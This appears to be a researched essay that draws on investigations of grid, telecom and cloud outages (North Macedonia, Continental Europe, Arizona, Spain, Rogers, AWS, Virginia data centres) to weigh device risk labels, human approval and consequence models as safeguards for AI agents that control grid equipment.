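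Eleven months later, the neighbouring grid of North Macedonia failed for the opposite reason. At 04:59 on Sunday, 18 May 2025, the temperature was about 5 °C and households were using little heating or cooling. Demand was about 485 MW, compared with a peak of 765 MW that evening. The 400 kV lines were carrying little power, so they produced a surplus of reactive power, and the country had no reactors to absorb it.

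Voltage had risen steadily since February, especially at night, according to the ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026), written by specialists from European grid operators and regulators. The normal upper limit on the 400 kV grid is 420 kV, but from mid-April voltage exceeded even the short-term limit of 440 kV almost every day.

North Macedonia's operators, like their Bosnian colleagues, opened a line to reduce the surplus. They opened the 400 kV line between Bitola and Skopje on the evening of 16 May, as they routinely did at night, and it was still open on the morning of the blackout.

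This time it was not enough, and at 02:26 high voltage caused protection to disconnect two of the transformers that link the 400 kV grid to the 110 kV grid, which supplies all of the country's customers. Operators reconnected both within half an hour, but one disconnected again at 02:59 and they failed to reconnect it. More transformers disconnected at 03:35 and 04:06. Operators asked two hydropower plants to start generators to help control the voltage, but the last transformer disconnected at 04:59, before the generators were ready.

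The 110 kV grid lost power almost everywhere, while the 400 kV grid kept carrying power between neighbouring countries. Nothing had broken and no line was overloaded. The transformers' protection had prevented damage by disconnecting them one at a time, which also cut customers off from a grid that still had plenty of power.

To restore supply, operators had to lower the voltage enough to reconnect the transformers. They did this by opening two more 400 kV lines, one to Serbia and one to Kosovo, that were carrying reactive power into the country. The system was back to normal by 07:47. At 22:00 that evening, they opened the Bitola–Skopje line again.

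The loss of two 400 kV lines started a collapse in June 2024, but opening two 400 kV lines helped to end another in May 2025.

### Why the same line needs opposite treatment

The reactive power that a transmission line produces is nearly constant as long as the voltage is steady, while the amount it consumes grows with the flow. The two are equal at a level of flow called the surge impedance loading, or SIL. A line is a net producer of reactive power below the SIL and a net consumer above it.

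If Qc is the amount that the line produces and P is the power it carries, its net output is approximately

Qc × (1 − (P / SIL)²)

The four-line city example has so far included only limits on how much power each line can carry, but it can also include reactive power. Suppose each line produces 60 MVAR and has a surge impedance loading of 550 MW. At night, each line carries 150 MW and has a net output of about 55.5 MVAR. At peak, each carries 825 MW, one and a half times its surge impedance loading, and its net output is 60 × (1 − 2.25), or −75 MVAR.

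| | Four lines in service | Three lines in service | Effect of opening one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 600 MW | Surplus of 222 MVAR | Surplus of 156 MVAR | Removes 66 MVAR of surplus |
| Peak, 3,300 MW | Shortage of 300 MVAR | Shortage of 540 MVAR | Adds 240 MVAR of shortage |

Opening a line reduces the available reactive power both at night and at peak. This helps at night, when there is too much, but does harm at peak, when there is too little. The reduction is almost four times as large at peak because of the extra flow on the other three lines.

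Whether this causes a failure depends on the other equipment in the city. Suppose its generators and other devices can absorb up to 180 MVAR or supply up to 400 MVAR. At night, the surplus with all four lines is 222 MVAR, so the voltage rises too high and an operator has to open a line. With three lines the surplus is 156 MVAR, which the city can absorb. At peak, the shortage with all four lines is 300 MVAR, which the city can cover. If an agent opens one, the shortage grows to 540 MVAR and the voltage falls.

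None of the three remaining lines would be overloaded, so a consequence model that checked only for overloads would allow an opening that could cause a voltage collapse.

With four lines in service, the surplus becomes a shortage when demand exceeds 2,200 MW, or 550 MW per line. With three lines, this happens at 1,650 MW. Between those levels, opening one of the four lines turns a surplus into a shortage. At 2,000 MW, for example, the city would go from a surplus of about 42 MVAR to a shortage of about 84 MVAR.

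Both problems also feed themselves. The reactive power that a line produces grows with the square of the voltage. When voltage drops, the line produces less and needs more current to deliver the same power, so it consumes more. If v is the voltage as a fraction of its normal value, the net output becomes

Qc × (v² − (P / SIL)² / v²)

With three lines at peak, a 10 per cent voltage drop increases the shortage from 540 to about 743 MVAR. With four lines at night, a 10 per cent voltage rise increases the surplus from 222 to about 276 MVAR. The simplified formula assumes that customers use the same amount of power whatever the voltage. In June 2024, automatic transformers made that assumption more accurate by restoring customers' demand as the voltage sagged.

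### Would separate day and night labels be enough?

A defender of labels could accept this and give each device two ratings, one for busy hours and one for quiet ones. Opening a 400 kV line would be rated high-risk at midday and low-risk at night, while closing one would be rated low-risk at midday and high-risk at night. These labels would still be quick to look up and easy to audit. They would also clearly improve on a single rating, since the nightly practice in both countries shows that experienced operators already think this way.

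The events of June 2024 suggest that two ratings per device, one for peak load and one for low load, would be too few. At 11:06 on the day of the collapse, closing a 400 kV line in Bosnia and Herzegovina raised the local voltage enough to disconnect a power plant. Twenty minutes later, the Italian grid operator offered to disconnect a reactor it runs in Montenegro, which would have raised the voltage there. Montenegro's operators declined because the voltage at two nearby substations was above 400 kV. Within an hour, the region's voltage was falling uncontrollably, and ENTSO-E lists reactors that stayed in service among the causes of the collapse. By 13:02, Croatian operators who were restoring supply again had too much voltage, because the long lines they had just switched on were carrying almost no power. They connected a hydropower plant and a device that absorbs reactive power to bring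 the voltage down.

All of this happened in about two hours on one hot day, well within peak hours by any schedule. The surplus and the shortage were partly in different places, so no single rating could have been right for the whole region. The deciding factor was the flow on the lines, which time of day and season predict only roughly.

This is also a problem for the layered design. The four rules for the city limit how many lines agents may open, but the cap excludes actions that restore equipment. Even with all the demand figures correct, no rule would stop an agent that opened a line at 23:00 to lower the voltage from closing it again at 03:00, which could push the surplus back above what the city could absorb. An operator could fix this by making the state check cover voltage as well as flow, and by applying it to closings as well as openings.

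Neither blackout involved an AI agent or began with a wrong command, so they are evidence about how the grid responds, not how agents behave. Labels are still useful, because the equipment at the centre of both events belonged to the region's highest-voltage network, which would be rated high under any sensible worst-case labelling. An operator who required a person to approve every write to that network would have focused on the right equipment in both June and May.

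Bosnian operators open the Tuzla line almost every night, so the approver would soon see requests to open it as routine. A midday request would carry the same high label, so the label would not help the approver distinguish it from the nightly ones.

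## Can one small change bring down a network built to survive a single loss?

In November 2006, German operators opened a power line, and about half an hour later the grid of continental Europe split into three. They had opened the same line several times in earlier years, so they had good reason to think the opening harmless, much like operators who open the same line every night.

The N-1 rule is meant to stop the loss of one element from spreading. But it works only while operators are meeting it, and it doesn't cover a single change that affects many elements at once. At least one of these limits mattered in each of the five failures below.

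| Failure | Local change | Rating it had or would probably have had | Time until it spread | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe, November 2006 | Opening a line, then joining two conductors in a substation | Medium | 32 minutes after the first change, 17 seconds after the second | About 17,000 MW of demand; more than 15 million households |
| US Southwest, September 2011 | Switching at one capacitor bank | Medium for the bank, none for the transformers that overloaded | 11 minutes from first trip to blackout | About 7,800 MW; 2.7 million customers |
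| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Output cuts and disconnections at many plants | Low for each plant | Less than 90 seconds | More than 50 million people |
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Deleting one filter from a set of routers | Low, reduced from high | 2 minutes | More than 12 million customers |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Overwriting one address record with an old version | None published; the updates were automatic | Immediate | One service for about 3 hours, most others for up to 14.5, some database clusters for about 28 |

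Only the Rogers change had a recorded risk rating. The ratings for the power grids are estimates based on CIP-002's size and voltage criteria, although that standard does not apply in Europe and its current criteria are newer than the 2011 blackout.

### A line opened for a ship

In September 2006, a German shipyard asked the grid operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line at 01:00 on Sunday, 5 November, so that a cruise ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, describes careful preparation for that hour. E.ON Netz and two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO and TenneT, each checked their own grids and found them heavily loaded but N-1 secure. They also reduced how much power traders could send from Germany to the Netherlands.

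At about noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the switching forward by three hours, to Saturday evening. E.ON Netz checked its own grid again and provisionally agreed. It didn't tell its neighbours until 19:00 on Saturday, when the trading rules no longer allowed them to cut the flow to the Netherlands. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) criticised this late notice.

Just before the switching, RWE TSO calculated that its own grid would stay secure. E.ON Netz's staff did not do the N-1 calculation for their grid and assumed from experience that it would stay secure too. They opened both circuits by 21:39. Flow on another line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf rose by more than 600 MW, and parts of the grid were no longer N-1 secure.

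The two companies each owned one end of that second line and had set their relays differently. E.ON Netz's relay would disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes, and RWE TSO's at 2,100. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its control room staff had not known about the lower setting. RWE TSO replied that it had supplied the figure years earlier and repeated it by telephone that evening.

Shortly after 22:05, the flow rose by another 100 MW, and RWE TSO asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's staff decided to join two of the Landesbergen substation's busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines connect. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but again they did not calculate the effect. UCTE later simulated the change and found that it raised the current by 67 amperes. The relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line two seconds after they joined the busbars, and other lines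 then tripped across the continent. Fifteen seconds later, the grid had separated into three parts.

The western part had been importing about 9,000 MW from the east. Its frequency fell from the normal 50 Hz to about 49 Hz within eight seconds. Many small wind and combined-heat-and-power units only had to stay connected down to 49.5 Hz. Generators in the west producing about 10,900 MW disconnected, which was more than the lost imports. Automatic load shedding prevented a complete collapse, and operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes.

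A device label would have drawn attention to both changes, because they involved the highest-voltage equipment in the area. But three companies had already studied opening the line at 01:00, and its label would have been the same at 22:00.

Requiring a second person to approve the busbar change might have prevented a bad decision, but E.ON Netz would still have needed an alternative. According to UCTE, changing power station output after 22:07 would have taken too long to help. E.ON Netz could have done this in the half hour before but saw no immediate need.

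### One switch in Arizona

On 8 September 2011, a technician went to isolate a capacitor bank at a substation in Arizona. The bank increased the power that a 500 kV line could carry. FERC and NERC (2012) report from their joint investigation that he had done similar work about a dozen times. An operator read him the steps from a written order, and he repeated each one back.

While arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote the time of step 6 on the line for step 8, then continued from step 9. One of the two steps he missed would have given the current a path around the bank. The next switch was therefore still carrying current when he opened it, and an arc formed. The arc caused a short circuit, and relays correctly disconnected the 500 kV line in 43 milliseconds.

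The line had tripped several times before without causing a cascade, most recently on 7 July. This time it was carrying about 1,400 MW towards southern California on a hot afternoon. Most of that power shifted to a group of lines entering San Diego from the north. About 23 per cent shifted to the lower-voltage networks in between, where it overloaded two transformers at the Coachella Valley substation.

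The load on those transformers jumped from 83 to 130 per cent of their normal rating. Their relays were set to act at 127 per cent, and both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. A third disconnected about four minutes later, and more and more power shifted to the northern lines. An automatic scheme then disconnected those lines to protect the grid beyond them, and San Diego and part of Mexico lost all power. Some customers waited 12 hours to get it back.

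The Coachella Valley transformers linked 230 kV lines to a 92 kV network. Because one side was below 100 kV, the companies did not treat them as part of the bulk electric system, which is the equipment that NERC's standards cover. Several companies therefore left them out of their studies, and the transformers had no criticality rating, even though earlier work had shown that they could affect the main grid.

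The original mistake is harder to blame on a missing label, because equipment at 500 kV is always at least medium impact under CIP-002. Two people had also gone through the switching order together, and the order was correct. The technician made the error afterwards, so approving the planned action could not have caught it.

FERC and NERC conclude that the grid was not N-1 secure that afternoon. The local operator's contingency analysis had shown part of the problem 44 minutes before the line tripped. According to FERC and NERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012), the analysis predicted that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other beyond its trip point, but the operator did not act on this prediction. The control room did not keep the display visible, and the alarm made no sound.

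The same event shows how hard it can be to judge whether an action is reversible. The line's owner told other operators that it would be back within minutes, and the regional coordinator held off giving orders. But losing the line had put the voltages at its two ends too far out of step. Reconnecting a line in that state can damage generators, so a relay would have blocked the attempt. Operators would first have had to reduce the difference by moving generation from one side to the other, and they did not have enough generation available to do that.

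### Ninety seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 had no single trigger like the technician's switch. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that there was "no single cause", according to Euronews (2026). The blackout is still useful evidence about small changes because many contributed to it, and most were ordinary.

Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW on a mild, sunny day. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, describes two episodes in the half hour before the collapse when power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also left less power on each line. Lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power, so the voltage rose.

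At 12:32, the voltage was still below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. The network collapsed less than a minute and a half later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
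| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Grids often cope with losing generation, but these plants had also been absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains that Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage.

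Suppose the plants absorbed 0.2 MVAR for each megawatt they generated. Cutting output by 500 MW would remove 100 MVAR of absorption just as the grid needed more of it, and disconnecting another 2,010 MW would remove about 400 MVAR more. Each loss would raise the voltage at the remaining plants and bring them closer to disconnecting. A plant that controlled voltage would instead absorb more as the voltage rose.

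The plants had very little voltage margin before they disconnected. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while many generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV. Some had protection that acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The N-1 rule covers the loss of one plant, but the same rise in voltage threatened many plants at once, so the first disconnection made the next more likely.

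Small generators added to the problem. About 208 MW of wind and solar connected to local networks either reduced output quickly or disconnected, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off when the voltage was too high. Grid operators could not see or control most of these units, which were smaller than 1 MW. Local networks drew more power from the main grid to replace the lost output. ENTSO-E found that this lowered the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

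Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed to counter falling frequency. Disconnecting customers does not lower high voltage and can raise it further by taking more load off the lines. The investigators' simulations also showed that heavier spinning generators, which slow changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

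CIP-002's threshold of 1,500 MW for power plants would not have identified the danger. None of the three disconnections reached that size, even though the second and third each involved several plants. The threshold measures lost megawatts, but the critical shortage was of capacity to absorb reactive power.

The danger of changing a setpoint is also hard to see from a device's label. Some plants had no limit on how fast they could change their output, and ENTSO-E found that these changes could affect the grid about as quickly as switching equipment on or off. When a plant runs at a fixed power factor, suddenly cutting its output also suddenly cuts the reactive power it absorbs. An operator who let an agent adjust output freely but required approval to switch any breaker would have treated two similar disturbances very differently.

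### A protective action that came too late

Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch them on and off by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. That was reasonable at the time, but it left less protection against the voltage rise that followed.

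Operators had 57 seconds between the start of that rise and the loss of the transformer near Granada. They would have had to notice the rise, choose a reactor and complete the switching. ENTSO-E concluded that they could not connect the remaining reactors in time, and the expert panel recommended automatic control.

A rule that sends every high-voltage write to a person would also have sent this one. Such a rule is based on the assumption that waiting is safe. That is often true when an agent wants to open a line for maintenance, but in Spain waiting was more dangerous than acting. A consequence model can account for this if it compares each action with doing nothing, though its result is useful only if the operator can act on it in seconds.

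However, connecting a reactor can also do harm. Reactors that stayed connected helped cause the voltage collapse in south-eastern Europe in June 2024. Operators could approve in advance a rule that allows connecting a reactor only when the local voltage is above a set level, and disconnecting it only when the voltage is below a second, lower level. A simple automatic controller can apply that rule without an AI agent or a model of the whole grid.

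Spain and Portugal did not fully restore their grids until the early hours of the next day. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind and says it shows how local developments can affect a whole system. This is a weaker claim than saying one local change caused the blackout. The 500 MW cut in output would probably have done no harm on a day with more reactors connected and a wider voltage margin.

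### One filter on a Canadian network

A bad configuration can spread through a computer network as quickly as failures spread through a power grid after a line sags into a tree. At 04:43 on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, deleted a filter from some of its routers. Within two minutes, the core of its network began to fail.

Distribution routers carry traffic between customers and the core, and the filter limited how much information about internet routes they passed on. Without it, they sent far more routes than the core routers could store and process, and the core routers crashed. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that a limit on the number of routes each core router accepted, which Rogers had not set, could have prevented the crashes.

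More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. The failure lasted about 26 hours. The company's mobile and fixed-line networks shared one core, as they do at many other companies, and its engineers also relied on that core to reach their equipment and one another. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, so they first had to work out which one to reverse.

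The core had spare routers and connections to protect against broken equipment, but they could not help when every core router received the same flood of information.

The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, and later changes as medium. Its risk algorithm lowered the rating for earlier successes, so after five phases without trouble it rated the sixth as low. Staff therefore did not need extra checks, senior approval or a laboratory test.

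A fixed label would have worked better here than a changing one. Xona Partners say that industry practice is to treat any change to this kind of filter as high risk and test it first. Rogers' algorithm did respond to new information, but that information was about different changes. The success of the fifth phase was weak evidence of what would happen when someone removed this filter.

The label would have needed to describe the change as well as the device. Replacing a fan in a distribution router carries a very different risk from deleting its route filter. Rogers has since introduced a new algorithm, and Xona Partners found that it would have rated the deletion as high risk.

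### An old plan at Amazon

Automatic software, rather than a person, made the change that started the failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, on 19 October 2025. This case is therefore the closest of the five to an agent acting alone, although no AI agent was involved.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the disruption. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find it through address records, which list the machines currently able to answer. One program regularly writes a new plan for these records, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. The copies run independently in different places so that the service can survive the loss of any one of them.

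Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. One copy was unusually delayed, and while it was still working, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the main address record with its old plan. The second copy then deleted that plan as obsolete, which left the record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to intervene.

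Both copies were working, and neither had lost its connection. Running three copies protected the service against a breakdown but also let two of them interfere with each other. The weakness resembles the outdated permissions that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about. Repeating the check immediately before each write would shorten the gap between them, but to eliminate it, the software must make the check and the write a single step that no other program can interrupt.

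Labeling the main address record as highly critical would have been accurate but of little use, because the software updates such records constantly and a person could not approve every update.

Engineers restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but other services took much longer to recover. AWS's system for starting virtual servers had lost contact with many physical machines during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system.

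Later that morning, automatic protection made the failure worse. New servers came into use before their network connections were ready, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them, and the system removed working capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 09:36, more than two and a half hours after monitoring detected the problem.

In Spain, the voltage readings showed a real problem and people were too slow to respond, so the reactors needed automatic control. AWS had to turn automatic control off because its health checks were reporting a false problem. AWS has decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a system that shares traffic among servers) can remove after failed checks. Like the hourly cap in the four-line city, this limits the damage even when the readings are wrong.

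### How often does a small change spread?

All five changes are well known because they ended badly, but most switching does not end badly. A defender of device labels can reasonably ask how many harmless changes were made for each of these failures.

The public record is a poor guide to how often one loss leads to another because it mostly leaves out the harmless losses. ENTSO-E's expert panels investigate only major incidents, and AWS's *Post-Event Summaries* cover failures with "broad and significant customer impact". A proper estimate would count all the times a line opened or tripped in a year, and how many of those were followed by another loss. Investigators of a single blackout have little reason to collect those figures, but their reports contain some partial counts.

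These counts support the defenders. E.ON Netz had disconnected its line several times to let ships pass, without trouble. The 500 kV line in Arizona had tripped repeatedly without a cascade. Rogers had completed five phases of its upgrade, and Bosnian operators disconnect one of their main lines almost every night.

A record of success is weaker evidence than it looks, though, when failures are rare. If a change has gone well n times in a row, and each attempt carries the same independent risk, the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

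1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 350 | 0.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Even if Rogers' five phases had all been alike, their success would have been consistent with a failure risk of almost one in two per phase. A year of nightly line openings without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not 1 in 1,000.

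Whether that is good enough depends on how many changes agents make. Suppose they make 500 a night, or 182,500 a year. If 1 change in 100,000 causes a blackout, the operator should expect nearly two blackouts a year. At 1 in 10 million, it should expect one about every 55 years. Someone who had watched a few thousand changes go well could not tell either rate from zero.

An average rate also hides the difference between safe and unsafe operating states. Suppose 99 per cent of line openings happen when the grid has ample spare capacity and are harmless, while the other 1 per cent each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. The average risk is 1 in 100,000. An operator who could recognise the dangerous 1 per cent could have a person check those openings and let agents do the rest alone.

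The 2011 blackout gives some support to this picture. FERC and NERC calculated how heavily the Coachella Valley transformers would be loaded after the loss of the 500 kV line, for different levels of flow and local generation. The transformers stayed below their trip point in some combinations but not in others. With 600 MW more generation near the California end of the line and 600 MW less in Arizona, their load would have reached about 111 per cent of the normal rating. They disconnected at 127 per cent, so under those conditions the technician could have made the same mistake without tripping them.

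## Do many low-rated devices add up to a high risk?

Most grid control systems fall into the low-impact category of CIP-002. In October 2022, a team of security and compliance specialists assembled by NERC reported on whether that category was safe. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* found that the systems are "truly low impact" individually, but warned that someone who controlled many of them at once could disturb a whole interconnection, one of North America's large power grids.

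NERC's board had asked for the review at a meeting in February 2021, two months after the discovery that attackers had compromised Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. Orion had privileged access to the networks of many companies, so one compromise could reach them all. At the same meeting, the board withdrew a version of CIP-002 that would have moved some control centres into the low category.

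Like other defenders of device labels, the reviewers relied on the grid's ability to survive the loss of any single element. An earlier NERC survey found that nearly all low-impact power plants were smaller than 500 MW. Nearly all low-impact substations had at most one line above 300 kV, or two between 200 and 300 kV.

That argument doesn't cover devices that fail together. Several small plants with separate controls can all be rated low impact, even if losing them at once would remove more than 1,500 MW, CIP-002's threshold for a single plant.

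The reviewers still advised NERC to keep the rating criteria. CIP-002 covers millions of computer devices, and the reviewers worried that treating them all as important would draw attention away from the systems that could do the most damage alone. They recommended keeping the low label and adding protections for all equipment with that label.

### What FERC required in 2026

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) made three of those protections mandatory on 19 March 2026 for sites with low-impact systems that outside networks can reach. Companies must verify remote users' identities, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious communications to or between the sites. The detection requirement covers all traffic in and out, whereas an earlier version covered only equipment vendors' connections.

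Version 8 of CIP-002 lets more control centres qualify as low impact, so the low category will grow, but it will also have stronger protection. FERC estimated that the paperwork for CIP-003-11 would cost each of 1,673 companies $14,938 over three years, compared with $194 for most companies under the new rating criteria.

Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard was incomplete. Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" because it would not require a company to act on what it detected. He wanted response requirements, shared regional security centres and help for small utilities. Ravnitzky asked for response deadlines and for divided networks, or an equivalent safeguard, so that an intruder at a low-rated site could not reach more important systems.

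FERC declined to add these conditions. It found NERC's focus on access and detection reasonable, and noted that companies must already have plans for responding to security incidents at low-impact sites. It also expected the new controls to make movement between systems harder. It decided against ordering another study of the threat because NERC was already doing related work.

None of the three controls limits what an authorised user may do, which is the larger gap for AI agents. An agent with valid credentials would pass the identity check, and its commands would not look malicious. It could open breakers at forty sites by mistake even if the company complied fully with CIP-003-11. Ravnitzky's proposal to divide networks would do more to contain such an agent, unless the company gave it access to every part.

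### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

A coordinated attack hit many small sites in Poland on 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run their local grids, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer security teams. The farms kept generating, and the national grid operator saw no effect on the power system's stability.

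The attacker had enough access that generation might have stopped as well, but the investigators concluded that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that the attacks that month also stopped a turbine at a small heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The plant had a short outage, but its customers did not lose heat.

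This is good evidence for low labels, because a single attacker reached dozens of sites with little effect on the grid. But the investigators limited their conclusion to the conditions of that day. Thirty farms supply a larger share of a country's power when it is windy and demand is low. Losing contact with a wind farm also matters little when the grid is stable, but when voltage is rising, operators may need to change that farm's output.

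### Data centres that left together

Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid on 10 July 2024 without any attack. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester, which caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, in case the fault had been temporary, and each attempt caused another short circuit.

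Six faults occurred in 82 seconds, and the relays cleared each one correctly. Each fault briefly cut the nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The data centres' own equipment responded by switching to backup power, and the grid unexpectedly lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

Many of the data centres had similar controls, which counted voltage dips and moved the whole site to backup power after a set number in a set time, typically three in a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

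DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved, an average loss of 25 MW each. The grid could easily lose any one of them, so a label based on a single site would correctly have been low. But the counting rule made them act as one large load. The delay between reconnection attempts, an ordinary setting on one power line, determined whether three dips fell within the same minute. NERC now advises grid companies to consider the possible loss of demand when choosing such settings.

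A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sequence of events and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. It is a presentation for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | Failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line | Loose conductor on a 230 kV line |
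| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normal is 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | After hours, for most of the demand | Within 30 minutes |

The 2026 event had two waves. In the first, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) The first disconnections therefore led to the second, as happened with power plants in Spain in 2025.

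The four-line city shows why losing demand raises voltage. At its peak of 3,300 MW, its lines consume 300 MVAR more reactive power than they produce, and local equipment makes up the difference. Suppose data centres using 1,500 MW suddenly leave. Each line now carries 450 MW, and with the figures used earlier the four lines together produce a surplus of about 79 MVAR:

4 × 60 × (1 − (450 / 550)²) ≈ 79

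The reactive power balance has shifted by 379 MVAR. The city's equipment can absorb 180 MVAR, enough for the new surplus, but at the moment of the loss it is still supplying 300 MVAR. Until it adjusts, there is far too much reactive power and the voltage jumps. If other data centres are set to disconnect at that voltage, they may do so before the equipment adjusts.

Virginia's grid absorbed the simultaneous loss of 3,800 MW of demand without collapsing, which is a fair argument for low labels. Automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitors and connected reactors to lower the voltage. PJM reduced generation and was back within its imbalance limit in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows. But the loss was more than twice the size of the two before it, and NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such drops happen in seconds, leaving operators little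 or no time to respond.

### Common rules for small equipment

Data centres had no CIP-002 rating in any of these events. NERC's standards did not apply to them, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, asking grid companies to take seven actions on data centres and similar loads, including better modelling. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies had to answer NERC's questions but faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

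FERC decided that voluntary timelines were not enough. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, it ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the draft rules would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above.

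That threshold is twice the average loss per data centre in July 2024. The comparison is rough, since a site can include several buildings and may not have disconnected completely. A rule for simultaneous losses could still repeat the weakness of the low-impact category if it exempts every site below a fixed size. Sixty exempt sites of 40 MW each would total 2,400 MW.

The first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models. They also leave out the behaviour that caused the losses. Rules on which voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through should follow in 2027. Without waiting for those rules, PJM sent FERC a proposal on 16 November to keep data centres connected through disturbances, as described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability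 Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC sent FERC its own proposal the same month.

Grid companies had the same problem with solar and wind farms. These connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output to alternating current, and many owners had set their inverters to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for keeping inverters connected through such disturbances. In 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards, and FERC (2026) reports that NERC submitted the second of three batches in November 2025. NERC also asked FERC for approval to extend its definitions of generator owners and operators to some plants outside the bulk electric system (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*).

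In each case, regulators left small equipment with a low rating or none, and tried to change how all of it behaves. This is sensible, because raising the rating of one 25 MW data centre would not have kept the other 59 connected. But if every owner sets equipment to tolerate only the minimum that a common rule requires, all of it will disconnect together in the first disturbance that is slightly worse.

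### Household demand

Each home uses far less power than a data centre, but there are many more homes, and software increasingly controls when they charge cars or run heating. Whether a sudden, coordinated change in their demand could start a cascading failure depends on how much margin the network has at the time and which protection systems respond.

Suppose AI agents manage electricity use in 200,000 homes in the four-line city. The price drops during the evening peak, and every agent starts charging a car at 3 kilowatts. Demand rises by 600 MW to 3,900 MW. Each line carries 975 MW, well below its 1,200 MW rating, so no line trips and nobody loses power.

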